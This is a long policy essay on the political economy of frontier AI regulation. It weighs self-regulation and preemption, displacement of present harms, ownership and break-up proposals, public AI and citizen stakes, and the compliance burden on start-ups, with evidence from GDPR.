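*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents an economic model of why companies might restrain themselves for political reasons. In the model, a firm faces activists who can boycott it. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation is bad for the firm and good for activists who will keep up a costly boycott. With a regulator, these results reverse. The firm regulates itself to head off public regulation, while the activists start and continue boycotts to make it more likely. The model explains what a firm has to gain from self-regulation, but not whether voters and officials respond as the firm hopes.

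The best direct evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). Its experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand regulation, responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

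The results for activists and officials are the most striking because one would expect people who work on environmental policy to notice when a programme is modest, whereas voters may know little about an issue and be easy to reassure.

The findings apply best to voluntary commitments and safety frameworks, which are also efforts by companies to restrain themselves. If whole-industry participation matters in AI too, a pledge signed by every leading developer would do more to reduce demands for legislation than one company's framework, though a prominent refusal to sign would spoil the effect. The more complete a pledge looks, the more political cover it may give, which is awkward for the people who organise such pledges.

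These findings carry over less well to binding law. Malhotra and colleagues studied reactions to companies' voluntary programmes. A weak statute might reassure people more, because it has the state's authority, or it might create an agency whose staff then ask for more powers. The experiments also concerned stricter environmental regulation, whereas Scott wants changes in ownership and labour. A voter who becomes less keen on stricter testing of AI models might still want to break up the companies just as much.

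It can also be reasonable to want less regulation after a company has improved its behaviour. If a factory voluntarily halves its pollution, there is less left for a law to do. To show that a programme misled people, researchers would have to show that demand for regulation fell by more than the harm did. People can measure pollution, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies can tell how much a safety framework reduces the risk from a model. The public might therefore be too easily reassured about AI, or might not believe the companies.

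A second set of results, from *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, seems contradictory at first. The paper notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private governance changes what voters want, with Malhotra and colleagues as an exception. Its two studies examined whether a change in corporate practice affects support for a law requiring that practice. Company announcements could increase support for the law, though the effects varied with people's political orientation. Perhaps a company's decision to act persuades some people that the problem is real.

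Both findings can be true because they concern different laws. The law in the later work would have required what companies were already doing, while the rules in the earlier experiments went well beyond it. So people might be glad to see existing practice become law and also lose interest in anything stricter. What happened to the modest and demanding bills in the American states fits this explanation fairly well. Lobbying and fear of losing investment could also explain those outcomes, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that critics of legitimation should worry more about a law that copies what companies already do than about one that goes beyond it.

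### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Critics were still making the displacement claim well after the 2023 summit. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, accuses the industry of using fantasies of technological dominance to hide its financial weakness and deflect demands for regulation. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, a chapter of its *Artificial Power*, makes a more careful version of the charge. It argues that the public does not widely understand how the industry's incentives harm working people, partly because the best-known accounts of AI risk concern "technically framed bias" or existential risk, both often remote from people's material lives. AI Now thus counts bias, a present harm, among the distractions. It seems to object to treating AI as an engineering problem, whether the concern is bias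 or catastrophe.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more.

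This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in an ordinary reader's mind, at least over the course of a survey. But Marsh's complaint was about a government's attention, which is scarcer. A minister who spends both days of a summit on biological weapons has no time there to discuss data workers. The decision to leave bias and copyright out of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is a documented case of a narrowed agenda. Testing the claim properly would require counting hearings, bills and budgets over several years and comparing them with what would have happened otherwise.

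The displacement claim doesn't fit American politics in 2026 well. Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that opposition to data centres has become a major political theme and doesn't follow party lines. Residents object to present, local effects. One participant quoted in *Between Niti and Nyaya* called AI "an energy and a land use discussion". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* adds that AI has become a political issue about who controls the infrastructure, and that the industry's backers have responded by spending more on politics. This opposition grew in the same years as warnings of catastrophe, which may have slowed it but plainly didn't prevent it.

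Schneier and Sanders support the debate about data centres but fear that it obscures a larger issue, the concentration of power in AI companies and their political and financial influence. This complicates the critics' argument. If Schneier and Sanders are right, attention is indeed scarce, but a present, material harm can also draw it away from corporate power. The critics could then fault safety advocates only for having a prominent issue.

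Even some executives now talk about concentrated power. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Critics such as Scott would answer that he had replaced a question about ownership with one about access. They would have a point, because being able to use a company's product doesn't give people a vote on how the company develops it.

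### Whether a rule is worth having anyway

A company's interest in describing a danger is a reason to check the description, but the danger may still be real, as many of the critics agree. Scott writes that coordinated restraint may be necessary and warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, calls the companies' technologies extremely dangerous and objects that the companies deploy them without the public's consent. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as "a ruse", but propose their own way to structure safety talks. These writers disagree with the companies less about whether the danger exists than about who should have authority over it.

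A rule can also do good without changing ownership. Laws that required fire exits made factory workers better off without giving them the factories. A structural critic can reply that the workers also lost something if the fire code weakened a union campaign by making the owners look responsible.

Whether supporters of structural change lose more than they gain from oversight depends on how much it reduces the chance of that change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing rule prevents harm worth 10 units, that democratic control of the companies would be worth 100, and that there is an 8% chance of achieving that control without the rule. If the rule cuts the chance to 4%, the expected loss is 4 units and the rule is still worth having. Even cutting the chance to zero would lose only 8 units. But a critic who values democratic control at 1,000 units would reject the rule if it cut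 the chance by more than one percentage point. So people can agree about how much oversight calms the public and still disagree about whether to support it. Existing experiments don't establish the size of the effect for AI, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance of structural change.

There is less need to choose if the rules can include some of what the critics want. Marsh criticised the summit that produced the agreement to let governments test models before release, but he thought the agreement could strengthen European audits of high-risk AI if the new safety institutes also looked at labour, data collection and environmental effects. AI Now's programme includes a "zero-trust" policy agenda, so it also wants regulation, but of a stricter kind. Scott lists what data workers would need from a safety regime: labour standards, disclosure of who does the work and under what conditions,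 collective bargaining, protection from workplace surveillance, and a say in the use of what they produce. Legislators could put most of that list in the same statute as the testing requirements, although Amodei's five principles include none of it.

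## Proposals to change who owns and directs frontier AI

Even the strictest testing law would leave Google owning both its Gemini models and the data centres that run them. Some reformers would make Google give up one of them. Others want governments to build their own models, or want workers and citizens to have votes and shares in the companies. Most of these ideas are less developed than the licensing and testing schemes, and hardly anyone has tried them on an AI company, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

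### Splitting the models from the cloud

The advocacy group Accountable Tech wrote the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The framework would bar dominant cloud providers from owning or profiting from large commercial AI models, and it names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the companies that had captured the cloud market. The three groups argued that a company which rents out scarce computing power and also sells AI has an unfair advantage over its own customers, and that such companies rush out unsafe products to stay ahead of each other. American law has previously separated infrastructure from the businesses that rely on it in railways, banking and telecommunications.

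Read literally, the ban would make Google choose between its cloud business and Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their valuable stakes in other developers. Amazon's holding in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet booked about $28.7 billion in similar gains, according to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. The developers spend some of their investors' money on computing from those same investors, who record it as revenue.

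The framework would also ban some uses of AI outright, including predictive policing and fully automated hiring and firing. For all other uses, companies would have to prove that their systems are not harmful, roughly as drug makers do, and their documentation would appear in a public federal database. Accountable Tech and its partners distrust audits, especially those that companies run or pay for themselves, because they think complicated regulatory regimes strengthen the industry's leaders and overburden small firms.

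Later proposals for separation go further. The AI Now Institute suggests either keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general models that other products run on) or making the big technology firms sell their cloud businesses. On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. When asked, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to keep one and sell the other, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

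Jayapal's split is one condition of a much broader federal charter. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would last ten years. A chartered company could not run a search engine or a social network, so Google and Meta would have to make a second sale. But the framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company". Its effect on each company would depend heavily on that definition. OpenAI rents its compute and might have little to sell, while SpaceXAI runs its models mostly on SpaceX's own hardware, and Anthropic has begun to sell computing capacity itself.

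Separation could also make it harder to enter the market. According to the AI Now Institute, start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic seemed about to disrupt the market at the beginning of 2023, but two years later the leading companies were much the same, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google were backing those two start-ups. A ban on such stakes would have protected Anthropic's independence but might have kept it small. A ban would matter less to Anthropic and OpenAI now that they could raise money by listing their shares, but it would matter to later start-ups.

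*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a milder rule that would forbid model providers to discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality against companies that build applications on their models. The rule would help those companies, but no company would have to sell any assets, and a new frontier developer would still need billions of dollars.

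A break-up does not by itself change who owns the industry. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the company's shareholders received shares in its successors, and John D. Rockefeller became richer. If Alphabet spun off Google DeepMind in the same way, Alphabet's shareholders would own both companies. They would lose the advantage of running the two together, which is the purpose of the separation.

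Breaking up the companies could spread dangerous capabilities. The split itself would not copy any model, but a cloud company with no model of its own would want to rent computing power to as many developers as it could, and more of them might reach the frontier. Models could then be stolen from more places, and any agreement to slow down would involve more parties. Jayapal's framework would reduce part of this risk by requiring federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, but unreleased models could still be stolen.

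### One agency for safety, markets and data

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that a law for a few frontier developers would be incomplete even if it worked. Developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them in the cloud and sell them through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later changes harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect data.

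Such an agency could notice things that a safety office would miss. For example, a competition official might see a problem if a cloud company, shortly before releasing its own model, told a rival developer that it had run out of chips. The agency would therefore change the answers to four of the five questions, and to the one about ownership too if it could order a sale.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a lighter body in summer 2026, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law and answers to a government commission, and that an AI version without similar law and supervision would leave the industry in charge of itself.

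In September 2026, Senators Peter Welch and Michael Bennet reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act, which resembles the broader idea. Broadband Breakfast's *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* (2026) reports that the commission would cover consumer protection, competition and the public interest, and could require companies to let customers move their data or to make their services work together.

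The president might control any of these agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a five-member body with some independence, but doubts that Congress can still grant that independence, since the Supreme Court has largely rejected independent agencies. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. Presidential control is more worrying when an agency has a broad remit, because an official who handles both mergers and model releases could hold up one to get concessions on the other.

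### Public models and public computing

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that wants governments and communities to build AI, argues in its white paper *Public AI* that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it. The coalition wants AI systems that everyone can use free or at cost, that the public ultimately controls the development of, and that nobody can later take private. Projects could range from a shared dataset to a public utility that trains and runs its own models.

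The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compares public AI to public roads and the postal service. Federally funded models would compete with private ones and set a standard of price, quality and ethics for companies to match. An accountable agency would decide questions that companies now decide, such as whether to train on copyrighted works and who gets access when computing power runs short. Private developers would keep their property and their right to release models, so the proposal depends on public models being good enough to attract customers away from private ones.

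That would take a lot of money. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, or $1.9 billion a day. The table shows how long the budgets of three public computing plans would last at that rate.

| Public plan | Sum | Time the five companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, a New York research consortium (2024) | More than $400 million, partly private | About 5 hours |
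| National AI Research Resource, as a US federal task force proposed it (2023) | $2.6 billion over six years | About 33 hours |
| European Union fund for AI "gigafactories" (2025) | €20 billion | About 12 days |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies' data centres also serve millions of ordinary cloud customers. OpenAI's spending on computing is a better measure of what a frontier developer needs, and Epoch AI puts that budget at roughly $50 billion for the year. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of the American plan's six-year budget in 19 days.

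Even this plan started without full funding. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that relied partly on computing donated by companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. In California, Senate Bill 53 revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The law provides for a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

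Smaller sums can still fund a useful model. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the European threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the 10²⁷ that HotAir gives for today's frontier models. Unlike a closed model, Apertus lets researchers study how training data affects a model, but it is unlikely to make OpenAI cut its prices.

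In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts this limit. He wants a "research commons" where scientists from many institutions would have frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and funding from governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private laboratories, but hopes that scarcity will push researchers toward designs and safety methods that those laboratories overlook. That could happen, though a poorer laboratory may instead fall behind. He puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions, so $2.6 billion might pay for one and leave little for its successor.

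A well-funded public developer could also join the race that safety advocates want to slow, because ministers would want results and its researchers would want to beat OpenAI. Supporters of a public laboratory can reply that it has no investors to satisfy and could set safety standards for others to adopt, as Public AI Network suggests. But a budget large enough to produce a model that holds down prices at the frontier would put the laboratory in the race, and a model too weak to compete would have little effect on the leading companies. The safest course is probably to aim behind the frontier and spend on testing and research, which would give the public more knowledge and some independence but little say over what OpenAI releases next.

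### Votes for workers and citizens

The public could also get a say inside the companies instead of competing with them. Jayapal's framework would reserve board seats for a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist, and would require companies to recognise unions and bargain with them. How much control this would shift depends on the number of seats. One director on a board of ten could read the board papers and ask difficult questions, so more people would know what the company is doing, but the other nine could outvote her.

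In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of suggestions for frontier developers, cites this system and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which in 2021 created employee shares with ten times the votes of common stock. It also suggests giving a board seat to a council of experts and members of the public, and describes a golden share, which lets an outside body stop the company if it violates its mission in specified ways.

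Employees may not use their votes as the public would wish. *Shared Code* warns that they can lack information and that a small elite among them stands to make a lot of money. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within five days. The employees may have thought that the board had behaved badly, but many also held shares whose value depended on the company surviving. Yet many employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 letter asking for help in slowing their own industry. So employee votes might restrain executives on some questions and support them on others. They would not help the Kenyan data labellers whom Marsh described unless the voting and bargaining rights covered contractors.

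Companies have already asked the public for advice. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes how Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, OpenAI paid for research on democratic methods, and Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's rules and reported that it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules, and less biased. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and changed some of its published rules for how its models should behave.

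These exercises had small effects on models or rules, but the companies decided what to ask and which answers to accept. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners which found that commercial labs tend to seek quick opinions on narrow points and seldom let the public help set the agenda. For instance, participants might discuss how a chatbot should talk about politics, but not whether the company should train its successor. OpenAI's 2023 experiments never became binding, according to One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*.

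Making a vote binding is not enough if the company sets the conditions. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to accept the result if at least 30% of users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88% of voters opposed the changes, which included abolishing the votes. But only about 670,000 people voted, and the rule required around 300 million, so Facebook made the changes.

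Citizens' assemblies have had more influence when a binding decision followed them. One Project, which wants citizens chosen by lottery to set limits for AI companies, cites Ireland and France. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion were advisory, but the government put both questions to referendums that changed the constitution. One Project wrongly calls the French climate convention's recommendations binding. President Macron promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many. For AI, the equivalent of a referendum might be a statute that requires a regulator to adopt an assembly's limits or defend its refusal in court.

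### Shares and dividends

One Project also wants the public to own part of the largest AI companies. It asks for a "governing share", held by institutions independent of whichever party is in office, so that the public could change a company's aims from inside. It separately proposes an AI dividend, which would collect part of the gains from AI across the economy and let citizens decide how to spend them.

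A governing share would be expensive to buy. If OpenAI or Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1 trillion, a tenth of the company would cost $100 billion, almost 40 times the six-year budget proposed for the National AI Research Resource. A legislature could instead require companies to issue new shares to a public fund as a condition of a licence, but this would in effect tax the existing owners, who would certainly challenge it in court.

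The US government has recently acquired two kinds of stake in industrial companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel. This gave the public a share of Intel's value but little control, because the government has no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. In June 2025, when a Japanese company bought US Steel, the government received a golden share in the steelmaker. That share gives the government no profits, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. Neither deal gave citizens the direct role that One Project wants.

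Capital accounts go further in distributing wealth. The government invests a sum for each person, who owns the shares and keeps the gains. Under a 2025 law, American children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 in an account invested in funds of American shares. Seven large technology companies make up roughly 35% of the S&P 500 share index, according to Tech Policy Press, so about $350 of a deposit in a fund that tracks the index would go into them. The child would own a tiny stake in Microsoft and Nvidia, but the fund manager would vote the shares.

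Redistributing income in this way does not change who has control. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but the payment does not let them decide where oil companies drill. Supporters of dividends can answer that money also gives people power, since those with a secure income can refuse bad jobs and afford to campaign. They can add that Alaskans defend their fund fiercely, so a dividend may survive changes of government that would weaken a regulator. These are good reasons to share the gains from AI, but they would not reassure someone who mainly fears that a few executives decide which models to build.

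The table compares the main proposals under the five questions.

| Proposal | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero Trust AI Governance* | Congress, which bans some uses outright | The company, if it can prove its system safe | The public, through a federal database | Cloud firms must give up large AI models | Less favouritism by cloud firms; less money from them |
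| Jayapal's charters | Congress and a charter authority | Federal approval for high-risk systems | Government testers; worker and public directors | Infrastructure and AI systems in separate companies | Charter needed, from Congress above $1 billion |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Congress and the agency, including market and data harms | Depends on the agency's powers | The agency | No change unless it can order sales | Easier if it enforces competition |
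| Public AI | Public bodies, for public models | Public bodies, for public models only | Everyone, where models and data are open | New public assets; private ones unchanged | Cheaper computing for small developers |
| Worker and citizen seats | Partly the new directors or councils | The board, with new votes | The new directors | No change, or more voting shares for employees | No change |
| One Project's public stakes | Citizens' assemblies | Public shareholders, in proportion to their votes | Public shareholders | The public, in part | No direct change |

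### The chances of any of this happening

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Anton Leicht expected three political obstacles to spreading power over AI more widely. Developers earn more from products that suit centralised control, governments do not like to lose a means of control, and the public may prefer financial relief to a more active role. The second obstacle applies fully to Konwinski's open commons, but less to a new agency or a public laboratory, which would give governments more control. One Project thinks the public already supports its position and cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help to set AI rules. But agreeing required nothing of respondents, and the question did not mention who would have to give something up.

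American politics has become friendlier to such ideas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in that month's elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new majorities have not settled what they want to do about AI, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Democrats also lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump. Jayapal's earlier bill to separate platforms from other businesses, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, passed the House Judiciary Committee but never became law.

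The government may not need a new law to take stakes in AI companies. One Project thinks the most plausible route is a crisis in which an AI company needs a bailout and the government can ask for shares in return. The Intel deal was somewhat similar, since Intel was struggling and the government paid for its shares with subsidies it had already awarded the company. Frontier developers can still raise huge sums from private investors, so for now the government has much less to offer them.

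## The case that oversight protects large developers from competition

A new safety rule usually costs a start-up more, relative to its income, than it costs Google. Free-market writers, open-weights advocates and competition reformers therefore fear that oversight will protect the leading developers from rivals who might otherwise weaken them. They disagree about the remedy. The free-market writers want fewer AI-specific laws, and the open-weights advocates want governments not to regulate downloadable models. The reformers want strict rules written without the companies' involvement, along with tougher action against monopolies.

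### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains why companies sometimes want regulation. When Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed rules, he expected industry to welcome his help against the costly ones. Some industry representatives instead worried that he would get rid of those rules.

His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week. Officials were content, since a rule that closes every bar is easy to administer.

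In the AI version, safety researchers are the Baptists and frontier developers are the bootleggers. The alliance can work even if everyone in it is sincere. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, Europe director of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for pacing suspicious because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. She thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

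The analogy is imperfect because bootleggers gained from the Sunday laws by ignoring them, whereas OpenAI would have to obey a testing law along with everyone else. OpenAI would gain only if the law hurt its competitors more. A bootlegger's support also doesn't prove that a law is bad, since closing the bars may have helped some drinkers.

### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose complying with a safety law costs a developer $10 million a year for testers, auditors and lawyers. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers all developers and then if it covers only those with revenue above $500 million.

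| Annual revenue | Law covers everyone | Law starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | Exempt |
| Just under $500 million | 2% | Exempt |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

A company with $20 million of revenue could hardly survive the first version of the law, but it pays nothing under the second. The burden now falls hardest on a company that has just crossed the threshold, which pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the company with $50 billion. A company just below the threshold therefore has a reason to stay there. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it must sell another $50 million to recover the $10 million, and it might prefer to sell itself to a larger company. Legislators could soften this by phasing the duties in, such as by requiring reports at $500 million and outside audits only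 at several billion.

In practice, compliance costs are only partly fixed, because a larger company has more models to test and more incidents to report. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites California's 2018 privacy law as a rule whose costs large firms could absorb more easily. A 2019 official assessment for the state's attorney general put the initial cost at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee for a firm of ten and $200 for a firm of 10,000, so the cost grows with the company, but much more slowly than its headcount.

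The frontier AI laws in California and New York largely exempt small companies. California applies its full set of frontier duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Of the duties in these laws, an audit is probably the closest to a fixed cost.

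Europe's threshold for its heaviest duties, 10²⁵ operations, applies to companies of any size. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the European Commission also uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a classification that carries lighter duties.

How much these duties matter depends on a developer's other costs. An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The table shows the approximate cost of a single training run if an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

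| Operations in training | Where the figure comes from | Computing cost | $10 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | European threshold for systemic risk | $14 million | About 70% |
| 10²⁶ | California's threshold | $140 million | About 7% |
| 10²⁷ | HotAir's figure for today's frontier models | $1.4 billion | About 0.7% |

The full cost of a new frontier model is higher because it includes experiments, failed runs and salaries. Konwinski put it in the billions. Even a hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year is small by comparison. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up the quality management system the AI Act requires for high-risk products, such as hiring software, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone make biological weapons surely costs more, but perhaps not enough to deter a company that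 is about to spend billions.

Compliance costs are therefore unlikely to stop a serious newcomer at the frontier. They matter much more to a company that trains a respectable model for $14 million, and there will be more such companies. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

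A revenue threshold avoids that problem but exempts well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Anthropic's proposal to cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research would include such a laboratory once it spent that much.

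Waiting for a licence can cost a developer more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and waits three months for a licence spends $150 million before it can sell anything, which is 15 times the assumed annual cost of compliance. Google can sell its previous model while it waits. A licensing authority with no deadline for its decisions may well be worse for a newcomer than an expensive audit.

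Fines can also burden small companies more than large ones. Under the AI Act, even a company with an annual turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, three-quarters of that turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small company would probably never pay the maximum, but its investors might still worry.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence that regulation can favour large firms comes from privacy law. On 25 May 2018, the European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits the use of personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied how websites responded. Many sites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts those vendors directly, so the researchers could identify a site's vendors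 by visiting it. They did this repeatedly during 2018 for more than 27,000 leading sites, using a connection that appeared to belong to a French user.

One week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and the biggest vendors had a larger share of what was left. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The fuller working paper, *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), reports that the index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. In advertising it rose from 348 to 436, or 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook in the calculation, concentration fell slightly.

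The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. The overall index was also low throughout, partly because it covers many kinds of service. By comparison, the three largest cloud companies' market shares of 26%, 19% and 16% alone would give an index of about 1,290.

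Fixed compliance costs were probably not the main cause. Johnson and colleagues studied choices made by the vendors' customers, who may have kept Google because its service was better or because a large vendor seemed legally safer. The same could happen in AI. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties. A cautious purchasing department might conclude that OpenAI is a safer supplier than a start-up, even if the law fully exempts the start-up. A revenue threshold can't prevent that, but a cheap public certificate for small developers might.

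Competition reformers can answer that the GDPR was hardly enforced at first. Regulators fined no companies in this industry for breaches until the end of 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Firm enforcement against the largest vendors in 2018 might have had a different effect. In *Europe's Tech Firms Need Regulation to Grow*, Von Thun defends the GDPR and the AI Act against attempts to weaken them, and wants tough enforcement against the biggest technology companies and major investment in European ones.

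### Fewer rules or different ones

Dickinson would rely mostly on laws that predate AI, such as those on injury liability, contracts and fraud, and let courts adapt them case by case. He argues that legislators know too little about a technology that is still changing. Like Scott, he expects the companies to help write the rules, and he thinks they will recommend their own internal practices as the standard. A competitor that builds its models differently would then have to imitate the incumbent or pay for exceptions.

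The free-market Civitas Institute offers drug approval as a warning, claiming that clinical trials and long official reviews have made "upstart drug developers" a contradiction in terms. This is overstated, since small biotechnology firms discover a large share of new medicines. But many sell their discoveries to large drug companies, or partner with them, before the most expensive trials. An AI licence could similarly lead to many start-ups but few that stay independent.

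General law burdens small companies too. A lawsuit can cost millions of dollars and take several years, and a developer can't know beforehand what a court will consider careful. The damages from a catastrophe could also far exceed a start-up's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make the start-up careful.

Ball suggests a compromise in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. Several bodies could compete on price, which should help small developers. But a developer that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits that its larger competitors were protected from, so even an opt-in scheme can favour incumbents.

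Reformers reply that fewer rules would leave the main barriers in place. R Street Institute's free-market paper *The political economy of artificial intelligence* repeats the charge that AI incumbents often write the regulations. But it also reports that a handful of firms increasingly control the chips and data for training, and that business customers complain about the cost of switching models. Repealing a disclosure law would not change either problem. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie, in *AI and Market Concentration*, also blame market concentration on high entry barriers and anticompetitive practices.

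Von Thun would keep safety rules but not let the industry define them. He told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel", and he prefers the AI Act, which sets developers' duties in law. He would add competition rules and require AI products to work with competitors' products, so that customers can switch. This combination seems to fit the evidence better than deregulation alone, because it addresses both the cost of rules and the advantages that large companies have even without them. However, it requires regulators who can handle both safety and competition, each of which is hard.

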